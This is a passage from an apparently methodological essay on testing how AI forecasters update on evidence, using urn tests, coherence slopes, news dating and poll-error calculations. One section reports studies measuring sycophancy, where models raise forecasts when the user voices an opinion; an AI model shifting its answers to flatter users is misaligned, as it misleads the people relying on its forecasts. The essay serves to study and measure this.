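A Bayesian has α = 1, and the estimate was 1.163. Unlike the weight w, α multiplies the old log odds as well as the evidence, so a forecast can become more extreme without new evidence. A model at 70% that follows this rule will move to 73% after one revision without new evidence, and to 86% after five. The single-step error is small enough that Farmer and colleagues call the behaviour near-Bayesian, but they prove that repeated revision is stable only if α is below 1. An urn test should therefore include runs of several placebo cards, starting from forecasts other than 50%, to reveal any such drift.

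The instructions can also change the result. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models judged a defendant over several rounds of evidence. Their answers correlated moderately with Bayesian posteriors, and still deviated from them when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. But when the prompt described a non-Bayesian rule in equations, the models could follow it accurately. An urn test for a forecaster should therefore use the forecaster's normal system prompt, with no added advice about Bayes' rule.

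### Correlation and the size of the update

The urn test compares a model with an outside answer. Imran and colleagues instead compare its updates with its own likelihoods, using a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite author, with Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as two of the candidates. The evidence is that the speaker likes reading "social observers". The calculation has four steps:

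1. Read the probability that the model gives to each author's name before the evidence. The log of the ratio between the two is the prior log odds.
2. In a separate context, read how probable the words "social observers" are after the speaker has named Austen, and how probable they are after the speaker has named Shakespeare. The log of this ratio is the expected update.
3. In another context, present the evidence first and read the probabilities of the two names again. The change in their log odds is the observed update.
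4. Repeat this for many pairs, pieces of evidence and conversations, and calculate the correlation between expected and observed updates.

The dataset has 6,460 such combinations in ten categories. Comparing two authors at a time avoids the need to list every author the speaker might have named.

A correlation shows whether larger expected updates go with larger observed ones, but it ignores their scale. Suppose a model starts at 50% and receives evidence with likelihood ratios of 3, 9 and 27 on three separate questions. It should move to 75%, 90% and 96%. If it makes only half of each update in log odds, it moves to 63%, 75% and 84%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every forecast is too timid. The size of the updates shows up in the slope of the line

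observed update = a + s × expected update + error

where a Bayesian has a = 0 and s = 1. In this example, s is 0.5. The intercept a should also be in the results, since a model that raised every forecast by the same amount in log odds, whatever the evidence, would still have a perfect correlation and a slope of 1.

The largest Qwen 2.5 model that Imran and colleagues tested, with about 15 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.74 but a slope of only 0.48. Its updates went in the expected direction 76% of the time. The correlation rose with model size in nearly every model family, so reporting only correlations would have shown steady progress and missed that the updates were about half the size they should have been. However, the slope varied with how improbable the evidence phrases were, so the small updates may partly reflect how the test measures probabilities.

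The researchers considered scoring models by the average squared gap between expected and observed updates. They rejected this measure because a model that gives every word the same probability would have expected and observed updates of zero, and therefore a perfect score. The urn test avoids this problem because the researcher sets the expected update, so a model that never updates scores badly.

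*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, by Ilanyan and Jain, found almost the opposite fault in poker. They collected 1,084 probability estimates from Llama 3.1 70B during two-player games and compared them with two reference calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using what the opponent's actions revealed. The model's beliefs stayed closer to the first. It gave the opponent's worst hands a probability of 17%, against 66% in the reference calculation.

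The model's poker updates were three to six times too large, but their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Calling this overreaction would be misleading, because the updates were nearly the same size whether the evidence was strong or weak. Dividing every update by four would bring the average size to about the right level but leave the correlation at 0.06. The correct update in poker depends on how the opponent plays, so part of the mismatch could come from the model assuming a different kind of opponent. Using cards drawn from a deck of stated composition rules out that explanation.

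Coherence can also decline during an interaction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games against opponents with a fixed but hidden strategy. Over the games, the coherence coefficient fell and the slope dropped from about 1 to below 1, meaning that the models' updates were about the right size at first but later too small. The models also gave extra weight to the first and latest rounds, whereas a Bayesian would weigh all rounds equally because the opponent's strategy was fixed.

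Sobotka and colleagues made these measurements with probes, simple statistical models trained to estimate the hidden strategy from the language model's internal activity rather than its stated probabilities. In most of their comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers, so the decay may not appear in stated forecasts. It is still a reason to test sequences of 20 or 30 cards as well as single cards, particularly for a forecaster that carries its forecast forward for weeks. The order of the cards should not change the final answer, so the researcher can also reorder them and check that the answer stays the same.

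### Separating evidence from opinion

People who use a forecaster often include their own view in the question. If someone writes that a bill will surely pass and the model raises its forecast, it may be flattering the user, or it may reasonably be treating the user's view as evidence. Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL to distinguish these two explanations. The researcher asks the model for a posterior under three conditions. In the first, the model sees only the evidence. In the second, the prompt adds that some unnamed person expects the event to happen. In the third, that person is the user.

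Suppose a model gives the bill a 67% chance of passing after the committee schedules a vote, 70% when an unnamed person predicts that it will pass, and 80% when the user does. The first 3 points could be a reasonable response to another person's opinion. BASIL counts the other 10 as sycophancy, because only the person giving the opinion has changed. Mentioning an unnamed person's prediction may already hint at what the user thinks, which would make the measured sycophancy too small. But a user who works in parliament might know more than an unnamed person, so the prompt should give both the same expertise.

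Atwell and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of judgement, including predicting how a negotiation or other conversation would end, and found sycophantic shifts in several models. The effect on accuracy depended on how the model otherwise updated. A user's encouragement usually moves a model further from the Bayesian answer if the model overreacts to evidence, but can move it closer if the model underreacts. For example, if a model should be at 67% but has moved only to 55%, a user's enthusiasm that lifts it to 65% makes its estimate more accurate without making it better at using evidence.

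The model's reaction to advice also depends on whether the advice agrees with it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as an ideal Bayesian's would when advice opposed its first answer, but only about 1.1 times as much when advice supported it. Averaging the two ratios would give about 1.8 and hide this difference. Urn tests should therefore include cards for and against the model's current leaning, with separate results for each.

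### When more text counts as stronger evidence

An AI forecaster that searches the web may find twenty articles about one event and two about another. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the amount of text affects a model's judgement. Nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, read 36 statements about two companies and chose one to invest in. The larger company had 16 positive and 8 negative statements, and the smaller one had 8 positive and 4 negative. In a similar task, the models read descriptions of the members of two communities and chose a teammate.

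The shares of positive statements were identical, so the researchers treated an even split between the companies as neutral. Human participants chose the smaller group more than 40% of the time, which was not significantly below half at the 1% level. Most of the models chose it significantly less than half the time, though two small ones, from the Llama and Gemma families, did not in the investment task.

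The models clearly responded to the number of statements, but this is not always a mistake. Suppose each statement were an independent signal of 60% accuracy about whether a company is sound. Each negative statement would cancel a positive one, leaving a net 8 positive statements for the larger company and 4 for the smaller one. From a 50% prior, the correct probabilities would be 96% and 84%, even though both companies have the same ratio of positive to negative statements. A forced choice also exaggerates small differences, because a model that thinks one company is slightly better may choose it every time.

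A researcher can give the model one signal, then repeat it in different words while stating that the source is the same. The repetition, like a second newspaper report of the same event, should not change the model's probability, so any change is a definite error. The researcher can also check for the opposite error, updating too little on new evidence, by adding signals that are independent. People tend to give too little weight to the number of independent signals, and a model that has learned to ignore repeated reports might do the same.

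In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), stronger evidence significantly raised the confidence that models stated, but GPT-4o's token probabilities did not correctly reflect changes in the credibility of a source or the specificity of its information. This is another reason to use the same method to obtain the model's probabilities for cards and for news.

### From cards to news

An urn test is about which deck the computer has already chosen, while a forecasting question is about what will happen next. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people make opposite errors on these two tasks, even when the information is the same. In their experiment, the monthly growth of a firm's share price varied randomly around an average of 100 if the firm was good and 0 if it was bad. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave either the probability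 that the firm was good or a forecast of the next month's growth.

With these numbers, the two answers should match. A participant who thinks there is a 70% chance that the firm is good should expect growth of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. But when participants judged whether the firm was good, they underreacted in 61% of answers and overreacted in 24%. When they forecast next month's growth, they underreacted in 40% of answers and overreacted in 54%.

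Much of the gap came from shortcuts. When judging the firm, participants left the probability unchanged in 30% of answers. When forecasting, they answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news in 20% of cases, as if they were certain what kind of firm it was. In another 12%, they repeated the latest growth figure. Showing participants their own probabilities for the firm while they made the forecast hardly reduced the gap, so difficulty with the calculation was probably not the main cause. But the gap shrank when they estimated growth in an earlier month instead of a future one.

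An urn test could therefore show underreaction in a forecaster that overreacts when asked about the future. The smaller language models tested by Bini and colleagues overreacted when forecasting a series, which is some reason to check for this. The check takes only one extra question. After showing the card, the researcher asks for the probability that the deck is Green and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that the next card will be a diamond. Suppose the Green deck has 60% diamonds, the other deck has 40%, and each card is replaced after it is drawn. A model that gives Green a 60% probability should then give the next diamond a probability of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52%.

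Presenting evidence as part of a story can change the size of an error without changing its direction. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), human participants overreacted both to signals drawn from an urn and to signals given in a story. One group's answers best fitted a standard Bayesian model with an added reaction strength, where 1 is correct. Their estimated strength was about 2.1 with the urn and 3.3 with the story. In a second group, whose answers fitted a different model, it was about 2.1 in both. So even in people, an urn test can't supply a fixed correction for reactions to news. A researcher who measured a reaction strength of 2 with an urn and then halved every reaction to news would leave some forecasters still overreacting.

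A better approach is to move from cards to news in stages, changing one thing at a time. The first stage uses cards with stated probabilities. The second puts the same numbers into a news story, for example as the shares of successful and failed bills that had a scheduled vote. If the model handled the cards correctly but now overreacts, the story is affecting how it uses the numbers. The third stage removes the numbers and checks whether the model's posterior is consistent with its own likelihoods. If it is, only the likelihoods remain in doubt.

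Passing all three stages shows only that a forecaster can use evidence a researcher gives it. A forecaster that searches the web also has to choose what to read. When Augenblick and colleagues let people buy cards before guessing, participants bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. A model that chose articles the same way could update correctly on every article it read and still miss the one that should have changed its forecast.

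## Dating the news and rating its strength

Someone has to work out when each piece of news appeared and how far it should move the forecast, both of which a researcher using a deck of cards would already know. They have to do this without seeing the model's forecasts, because a researcher who starts from a day when the forecast jumped and looks for the cause will nearly always find an article that seems to explain it.

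*Modeling Information Incorporation in Markets, with Application to Detecting and Explaining Events* (2013) works backwards from market prices in this way. Its algorithm finds price spikes in political betting markets and looks for sudden changes in the vocabulary of online news around the time of each spike. This can help explain a spike, but the resulting list of events omits any that should have moved the price and did not. A test of updating should instead start from a news archive and a calendar of scheduled events. One person should compile the record and freeze it before anyone opens the forecast log.

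### Four entries for each event

The record needs the time of the event, the time of the first published report, the first forecast that could have used that report, and a list of later articles that repeat it.

All times should be recorded in one time zone. *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) dates the first Biden–Trump debate to 01:00 UTC on June 28, 2024, while *How Election Shocks Impact Markets* (Amburgey, 2025) dates it to June 27. Both are right, since it was still the evening of June 27 in the United States, but mixing the two conventions in one record could place the reaction before the event.

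News usually spreads quickly. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) traced 25,000 stories through everything the main French news media published online in 2013. A story took 169 minutes on average to spread from the outlet that broke it to another, but a quarter took less than four minutes. Such delays rarely matter for a forecaster that runs once a day, unless the news breaks shortly before the run. If an article has no reliable publication time, researchers can follow *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), which used the earliest reliable timestamp from the page or a news database and made comparisons only by day.

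The first usable forecast depends on how the model gets its news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which one search agent collects sources at scheduled times and every model receives the same set. No model had access to an article missing from that set. If a model does its own searching, the record should give the time the article became available, and the forecast log will show whether the model retrieved it.

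Articles about betting odds need a separate label. Ibrahim and Zaki found that news articles quoted a market's odds about 33% more often in the days after a large, one-sided price move. An article reporting that a bill's odds have jumped may contain no news about the bill beyond whatever moved the market.

### Expected and unexpected news

In the earlier example, a bill had a 40% chance of passing, which would rise to 67% if the committee scheduled a vote and fall to 25% if it did not. Suppose a committee member now tells a newspaper that a vote is coming, and this raises the chance of a scheduled vote from 36% to 90%. If the leak matters only because of what it reveals about the schedule, the forecast should become

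0.9 × 67% + 0.1 × 25% = 62.5%

When the committee publishes the schedule two days later, the forecast should rise by only about 4 points, to 67%. If the committee doesn't publish it, the forecast should fall by 37.5 points, to 25%. The fall is nine times as large as the rise because the committee was nine times as likely to publish the schedule as not.

Economists make the same correction when they study how events affect share prices. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, calculate the full effect of an event as

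full effect = observed change / (1 − prior probability of the event)

For the bill, the full effect of a scheduled vote is the difference between 67% and 25%, or about 42 points. The market or forecaster had already given the vote a 90% chance, so only a tenth of that effect remains.

The leak has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and the confirmation that follows it has a ratio of 1.2. Their product is 3, the ratio the announcement would have had without the leak. If no announcement follows the leak, the ratio is 0.2. A rater who gave the announcement a ratio of 3 even after the leak would wrongly conclude that a model that moved by 4 points had underreacted.

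For every scheduled event, the record should include how likely the outcome seemed just beforehand, based on a market, a survey or a separate model. It should also include announcements that were expected but didn't come, dated to when they were due. If an announcement had no fixed date, the evidence from its absence builds up day by day.

Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race was partly expected. Tsang and Yang found that the price of a Harris victory on Polymarket had begun rising well before the announcement on July 21. Trump's price fell by at most about 4 cents and was down about 2 cents after four hours. Expectation does not fully explain the small drop, because very heavy trading on both sides suggests that traders also disagreed about whom the withdrawal helped.

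### Three articles from one source

Suppose three newspapers report the leak, each citing the same committee member. A researcher who rates each article separately at 2.5 and multiplies the ratings gets 15.6, which would take the forecast from 40% to 91%. The correct forecast is still 62.5%, because given the first article, the other two are about equally likely whether or not the bill will pass.

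News outlets often repeat earlier reports, usually without crediting them. Cagé and colleagues found that only 32.6% of the online content in their data was original. Excluding copying from news agencies, only 3.4% of documents named the competitor they had copied. Their software detected only word-for-word copying, so the true amount of repetition was higher. Text matching is a good way to find possible repeats, but someone still has to read them and check where each reporter got the information. If a later article adds a new fact, the researcher should rate only that fact, given what was already known.

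A language model can do some of the grouping. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system in which a model rates each piece of evidence separately and labels its underlying source. The system keeps one item from each source and combines the ratings by Bayes' rule. Without this grouping, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.088 to 0.158, which is consistent with the system becoming overconfident by counting the same evidence repeatedly.

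Articles from different sources can overlap too. Reports of a falling share price and of gloomy investors may both result from the same interest-rate decision. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* merges or drops factors that share a cause, and removes news that its starting probability already reflects. Disabling either check made its forecasts slightly less accurate, though the comparison covered only 37 events.

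### Ratings by people and by a separate model

Each rater needs the question, a summary of what was publicly known at the time, and the new article, but should not see the model's forecast or the outcome. Asking for two frequencies is easier than asking for a likelihood ratio. The rater estimates how many of 100 similar cases that ended in yes would have produced this news by the article's date, and how many of 100 that ended in no would have. Several people should rate each item independently, and the median of their ratings is a reasonable summary.

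Using human raters takes the most labor of these methods. Five people spending three minutes on each of 200 items would need 50 hours. If they remember what happened, hindsight may also bias their ratings. Even without hindsight, they may overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence, as people did in Augenblick and colleagues' card experiment. The next sections consider how such errors affect the comparison with the model's shifts, and how to calculate a poll's value as evidence without such guesswork.

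A separate language model is much cheaper. Murphy had one rate, from 0 to 10, how typical a set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and in another call how typical they would be if it were not. The strength is then

evidence strength = ln((score if yes + 0.5) / (score if no + 0.5))

Scores of 8 and 2 give a likelihood ratio of 3.4. Asking the model directly for the log ratio worked worse, because the strengths it gave were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

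Even the ratings from separate calls were too strong when added together. In the best version, which gave the rater a short summary of the earlier evidence, Murphy multiplied every strength by 0.35, which turns a ratio of 3.4 into 1.5. When the rater saw only the new search results, the best multiplier was 0.05, so the ratings were almost worthless. Murphy chose these multipliers on the same 80 questions used to score them, so other researchers can't simply adopt 0.35.

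*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* also found that GPT-5.4 exaggerated the strength of evidence. On questions about share prices, a second model judged 73% of GPT-5.4's likelihood ratios to have the right direction and 66% to have about the right size, with overstatement much more common than understatement. The second model had access to the outcomes, so the 73% is hard to interpret. From even odds, evidence with a true likelihood ratio of 3 will point towards the wrong outcome a quarter of the time, even if it is rated perfectly.

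Using a model to rate the news takes a modest amount of compute. Chen and colleagues' system used about 11,500 tokens per question, twice as many as a single prompt containing all the evidence, and about half of them went to repeating each rating to reduce noise. The rater should have a training cutoff before the news item, so that its training data cannot include the outcome. It should also be a different model from the forecaster, because a model that makes the same mistake about a resignation in both roles will appear to have updated correctly.

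### Moves in a market and revisions by a crowd

A researcher can rate the strength of news from market prices, without human raters, by converting the prices before and after the news to log odds and subtracting the first from the second. This takes little work if an active market exists for the same question, but the rating depends heavily on when the researcher takes the second price.

Tsang and Yang found that Trump's price rose by about 11 cents in the hours after the Biden–Trump debate, then fell back to 2 cents above its starting point within the four-hour window. If the price had started at 60 cents, the evidence strength would be 0.49 at the peak and 0.08 at the end of the window, a sixfold difference. The price also rose by about 11 cents after the attempt to assassinate Trump on July 13, but that rise lasted.

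A longer window gives a temporary price jump time to fade but also picks up other news. Elon Musk endorsed Trump 34 minutes after the shooting, and Biden endorsed Harris 27 minutes after withdrawing. Tsang and Yang therefore used 30-minute windows to study who traded, and a window from two hours before to four hours after to study whether price changes lasted. Snowberg and colleagues estimated that the US stock market rose 2.1% on news of Bush's victory over Kerry in 2004. A researcher without prediction-market data could reasonably have chosen among nine windows and three prior probabilities. The 27 resulting estimates ranged from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one matched the 2.1% figure. Because these choices can change the result so much, the window should be fixed before anyone sees the prices.

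Prices also move for reasons unrelated to news. *Prediction Markets?*, a study of more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, found that prices for identical contracts diverged between exchanges. Daily price changes were weakly correlated or tended to reverse the next day, which is typical of noise. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's while both exchanges listed the contract. One trader reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Polymarket during that time, but nobody has established how much of the gap this explains.

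Using several markets helps, but they may react at different speeds. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) found that Polymarket led other platforms over 5-minute intervals and Betfair led over an hour. Amburgey instead removed the part of daily changes in election probabilities that financial and economic news could explain. Because days with little trading were noisy, Amburgey also made a second series limited to elections and major events such as debates and scandals.

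Using another kind of reference forecast may change whether a model seems to overreact or underreact to news. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) found that Trump's chances on Polymarket rose after the assassination attempt, while a forecast based on polls did not change. A model that raised its forecast by 5 points would seem to underreact compared with Polymarket and overreact compared with the poll-based forecast.

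The remaining option is to compare a human crowd's average forecast on a forecasting platform before and after the news, usually over several days. This costs little if the platform already has the question, but is expensive if the researcher has to recruit forecasters. The usual error is to rate the news as too weak, because the average includes people who have not returned to the question. If a quarter of the crowd moves from 40% to 67% and the rest stay at 40%, the average rises only to 47%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.3 instead of 3. Counting only people who revised avoids this, but they may be the ones who found the news most important. Yuan and colleagues used forecasters' written comments to help identify which article prompted a revision.

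For most questions, the best compromise is probably to have people rate a sample of items blind and a model rate the rest. Comparing the model's ratings with the human ratings on that sample shows whether the model exaggerates the strength of the news, and by how much. Market moves are a useful check when the news was sudden and the market was busy.

### Placebo items, quiet days and reversed stories

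A placebo item should resemble real news in length, source and subject but have a likelihood ratio of 1. For the bill, it might be a profile of the committee's chair that doesn't mention the bill. But if the profile describes the chair as a skilled negotiator, it is weak evidence that the bill will pass, so its ratio is not 1. To reduce this risk, researchers can mix placebo candidates in with the real items and keep only those that the blind raters score at or very near 1. An old article also works as a placebo, but only if the model has already seen the information in it.

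Quiet days show how much a forecast moves when nothing has happened. The researcher should choose them from the event record and match them to the real events by weekday and time. Tsang and Yang used times matched this way to check whether the market behaved unusually after each shock.

On questions with a deadline, even a day without news is evidence. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) points out that the price of a contract on such a question combines whether an event will happen with when. Suppose a minister has a 40% chance of resigning within 30 days, and the risk is the same every day. After one day without a resignation the forecast should be 39%, and after ten it should be 29%. The researcher therefore has to subtract this expected decline before treating a day without news as a placebo.

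A reversed story changes only the key fact, so that the committee refuses to schedule a vote instead of scheduling one. A model that raises its forecast after both versions is responding to something other than that fact, perhaps the amount of coverage. The two shifts need not be equal in size. With the frequencies assumed for the bill, the original story has a ratio of 3 and a strength of 1.10, while the reversed story has a ratio of 40/80, or 0.5, and a strength of −0.69. Because the reversed story is false, the model must not have access to a search engine or to training data that would contradict it.

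### An example record

This record covers the question of whether parliament will pass the bill by June 30. The model starts at 40% and gives a forecast at 09:00 UTC each day. The last column shows the probability a Bayesian would assign after each news item, ignoring any decline as the deadline approaches.

| Item | Happened (UTC) | First published (UTC) | First usable forecast | Likelihood ratio | Strength | Correct forecast |
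|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee member says a vote is coming | June 1, 18:00 | June 2, 07:10 | June 2 | 2.5 | +0.92 | 63% |
| Two other newspapers repeat the claim | Same event | June 2, 11:30 | June 3 | 1 | 0 | 63% |
| The committee publishes the schedule, already 90% likely | June 4, 14:00 | June 4, 14:05 | June 5 | 1.2 | +0.18 | 67% |
| Six government members unexpectedly oppose the bill | June 9, 16:30 | June 9, 16:40 | June 10 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 50% |

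The first three ratings follow from the assumed frequencies, but the last is the median of five human ratings: 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The record should keep all five. Starting from 67%, the lowest rating gives a correct forecast of 38% and the highest gives 62%, so this item alone cannot show that a model overreacted by dropping to 45%.

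## Working out how far a poll should move a forecast

The five raters disagreed about the government rebels because they had little except judgement to rely on. With an election poll, a researcher can calculate the likelihood ratio, because thousands of past polls show how far polls tend to be from the election result. The calculation needs assumptions, but the researcher can write them down before seeing how the model reacted.

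### Why polls miss

A poll of 800 people can be wrong by chance, because a different 800 would have given different answers. In a close two-candidate race, this sampling error gives each candidate's share a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800), or 1.8 percentage points. News reports usually quote a 95% margin of error, which is about twice as large, here ±3.5 points. A forecaster cares more about the lead. Every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses, so the error in the lead is twice the error in a share. Its standard deviation is 3.5 points, about the same as the quoted margin for a share.

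Real polls miss by more than this. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error (root mean square) was 3.5 points on a candidate's share, or 7 points on the lead, about twice what sampling error alone would produce. The error on the share was 3.7 points in Senate races, 3.9 in governors' races and 2.5 in presidential ones. Ranges that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for only 73% of Senate polls.

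Part of the extra error comes from the polling firm. Each firm has its own way of finding respondents, wording questions and deciding who is likely to vote, so its surveys may lean the same way every time. Pollsters call this a house effect.

Other errors affect every firm at once. Pollsters struggle to reach the same kinds of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so a surprising turnout makes them all wrong in the same direction. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues put this shared error at about 2 points of vote share on average in Senate and governors' races, and about 1 point in presidential races. Averaging more polls doesn't reduce it. Its direction is also hard to predict, since the polls favoured neither party over the whole period.

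Finally, opinion can drift between the poll and election day. In a second set of 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of campaigns, early polls had larger errors than late ones, but polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as those taken a week before. Drift therefore explains little of the error in late polls, though it can account for much of the uncertainty several months before the election.

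### One poll, worked in full

Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate leads by about 2 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and expects later drift to average zero with a standard deviation of 4. If the two uncertainties are independent and normally distributed, the final margin has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5. The candidate wins if the margin is above zero, and the chance of that is

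Φ(2 / 5) = 66%

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Now a poll of 800 people shows a lead of 6. The forecaster should move its estimate of the current lead part of the way from 2 to 6:

new lead = old lead + K × (poll's lead − old lead)

K = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the old estimate, which is 3, and e is the standard deviation of the poll's error. If sampling error were the only problem, e would be 3.5 and K would be 9/21.25, or 0.42. The estimated lead would rise to 3.69. The poll would also make the forecaster more certain of the current lead, reducing the estimate's standard deviation from 3 to 3√(1 − K), or 2.28. The standard deviation of the drift would still be 4, so the final margin would have a standard deviation of 4.60, and the chance of winning would be Φ(3.69/4.60), or 79%.

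With a total error of 7 points, K falls to 9/58, or 0.16. The estimated lead rises only to 2.62 points, the final margin has a standard deviation of 4.86 points, and the chance of winning is 71%. The table also includes a state-level presidential poll, whose typical error on the lead is 5 points.

| Assumed error in the poll's lead | K | Chance after a lead of 6 | Likelihood ratio | Chance after a lead of 2 |
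|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points, sampling only | 0.42 | 79% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 points, typical presidential poll | 0.26 | 74% | 1.5 | 66% |
| 7 points, typical over all races | 0.16 | 71% | 1.3 | 66% |

In log odds, the poll has a strength of 0.67 if we count only sampling error and 0.23 if we count the total error. If a researcher tests a model using the published margin of error, which covers only sampling error, a model that correctly moves to 71% will seem to have used only a third of the evidence. A model that moves to 79% will seem perfect even though it has overreacted by a factor of nearly three.

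The last column shows that a poll with the candidate 2 points ahead barely moves the forecast, because the forecaster already expected that lead. A poll with the candidate only 1 point ahead should lower the forecast slightly, even though the candidate is still winning. A researcher who asked raters whether each poll was "good for the candidate" would get the direction of that update wrong.

The same poll moves the forecast more near the election, because less drift can follow it. If the remaining drift has a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 4, the forecast starts at 71%, and a poll showing a 6-point lead with a total error of 7 points raises it to 78%. The forecast can also rise without a surprising poll. If surveys keep the estimated lead at 2 points with a standard deviation of 3 until the eve of the election, the chance of winning rises from 66% to 75% because less time remains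 for drift. This doesn't violate the martingale property, because the lead could have shrunk during that time but didn't.

The calculation has two weaknesses. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured error against the final result, so their 7 points already include a little late drift, and adding drift separately counts it twice. The more serious weakness is that the formula for K assumes the errors in the old estimate and the new poll are independent. If the estimate of 2 points came from earlier polls, it shares some error with the new poll, and a standard deviation of 3 for the current lead is probably too small.

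### Why a second poll counts for less

Suppose the same firm immediately surveys another 800 people and again finds a lead of 6. The new sample has its own sampling error, but the firm's methods and the problems it shares with other firms have not changed.

To calculate how far the second poll should move the forecast, the researcher has to split the 7-point error into its sources. The shared error of about 2 points of vote share corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 5 points on the lead, if such errors are normally distributed. Sampling error has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Assigning the rest to the firm gives a firm-specific standard deviation of 3.4 points, since 5² + 3.5² + 3.4² is about 7². This is a simplification, because some of the remainder comes from how pollsters weight their respondents and varies from one survey to the next.

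| Polls, all showing a lead of 6 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| One poll | 70.5% |
| Two polls by the same firm | 71.1% |
| Two polls by different firms | 71.8% |
| Any number of polls by the same firm | At most 71.8% |
| Any number of polls by any number of firms | At most 74.0% |

The first poll adds 5 points. A second poll adds 0.6 if it comes from the same firm and about 1.2 if it comes from a different one. If the researcher treated all polling error as sampling error, enough polls would take the forecast to 93%. An AI forecaster that reads ten polls in one search and moves from 66% to 90% has probably made this mistake, which is like counting several newspaper reports of one leak as separate evidence.

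If other firms' polls reveal a house effect, the researcher should subtract it first. For example, if the firm usually shows this candidate 3 points further ahead than other firms do, the researcher should treat a 6-point lead in its poll as a 3-point lead, and the forecast should rise by about 2 points instead of 5.

Repeated polls by one firm are more useful for measuring change because, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note, errors that stay constant cancel when one poll is subtracted from another. If a firm's first poll shows a lead of 2 points and its second a lead of 6, only the two sampling errors remain in the difference, so the 4-point change has a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. If the polls came from different firms, the two house effects would also remain, and the standard deviation would be about 7. Either way, a 4-point rise could easily be chance.

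### Swings caused by who answers

The cancellation fails if the kind of person who answers polls changes between them, which is most likely just after a big event. In mid-September 2012, a Pew Research Center survey had Barack Obama ahead of Mitt Romney by 51% to 42%. In early October, just after their first debate, Pew had them tied at 46%. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) noticed in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 had also fallen, from 47% to 42%, while the share who remembered voting for John McCain had risen from 32% to 37%. The debate could not have changed how people voted in 2008, so either their memories had changed or Pew had reached more Republicans.

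Ordinary polls cannot distinguish these explanations, because they interview new people each time. Gelman and colleagues therefore used a panel of Xbox users who had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote before the debate. After they adjusted for age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's share of the two-party vote dropped by six points in the four days after the debate. Adjusting for the panelists' politics as well reduced the drop to two to three points. Just 0.5% of panelists switched from Obama to Romney around the debate, and 0.2% switched the other way. Most of the swing came from Democrats becoming less willing to answer.

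The Xbox panel was 93% male, so it needed heavy statistical adjustment to resemble the electorate. But the research institute RAND got a similar result from a very different panel, whose members were paid and responded at a rate of about 80%. Obama's support in that panel never fell below 51%, while Pew showed it falling from 55% to 48%. People who stop answering polls may also be less likely to vote, in which case the swing would have predicted the result. Gelman and colleagues consider this speculative, because Democrats were answering again by the third debate.

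Polls published just after a debate can therefore share an error that the previous week's polls did not have. A six-point drop in share is a 12-point drop in the lead, but only 4 to 6 points of that remained after adjustment. A model that lowers a candidate's chances as far as the unadjusted polls suggest has overreacted, even if its arithmetic is correct. The researcher should therefore record whether each pollster weights its sample by past vote or party, and assume a larger error for those that do not. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of national polls used some political weighting in 2024.

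### Forecasters who disagreed about the 2026 midterms

Professional election forecasters do these calculations in far more detail, but they don't agree closely enough to supply a single correct update. In the 2026 US midterms, they disagreed by almost 20 points about the chance that Democrats would win the Senate, although they used many of the same polls. The table's figures come from Political Wire's *Forecasters Favor Democrats to Win House and Senate* (2026) for October 3, Stevenson's *Who will win the midterms?* (2026) for late October, and Stevenson's *Final Polls Reveal Democrats' Chances of Flipping the Senate* (2026) for the eve of the election. FiftyPlusOne's final figure comes from its own account, Morris's *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026).

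| Forecaster | October 3 | October 22–23 | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 71% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 72% | – | 79% |
| VoteHub | – | 60% | 68% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 54% | 57% | 65% |

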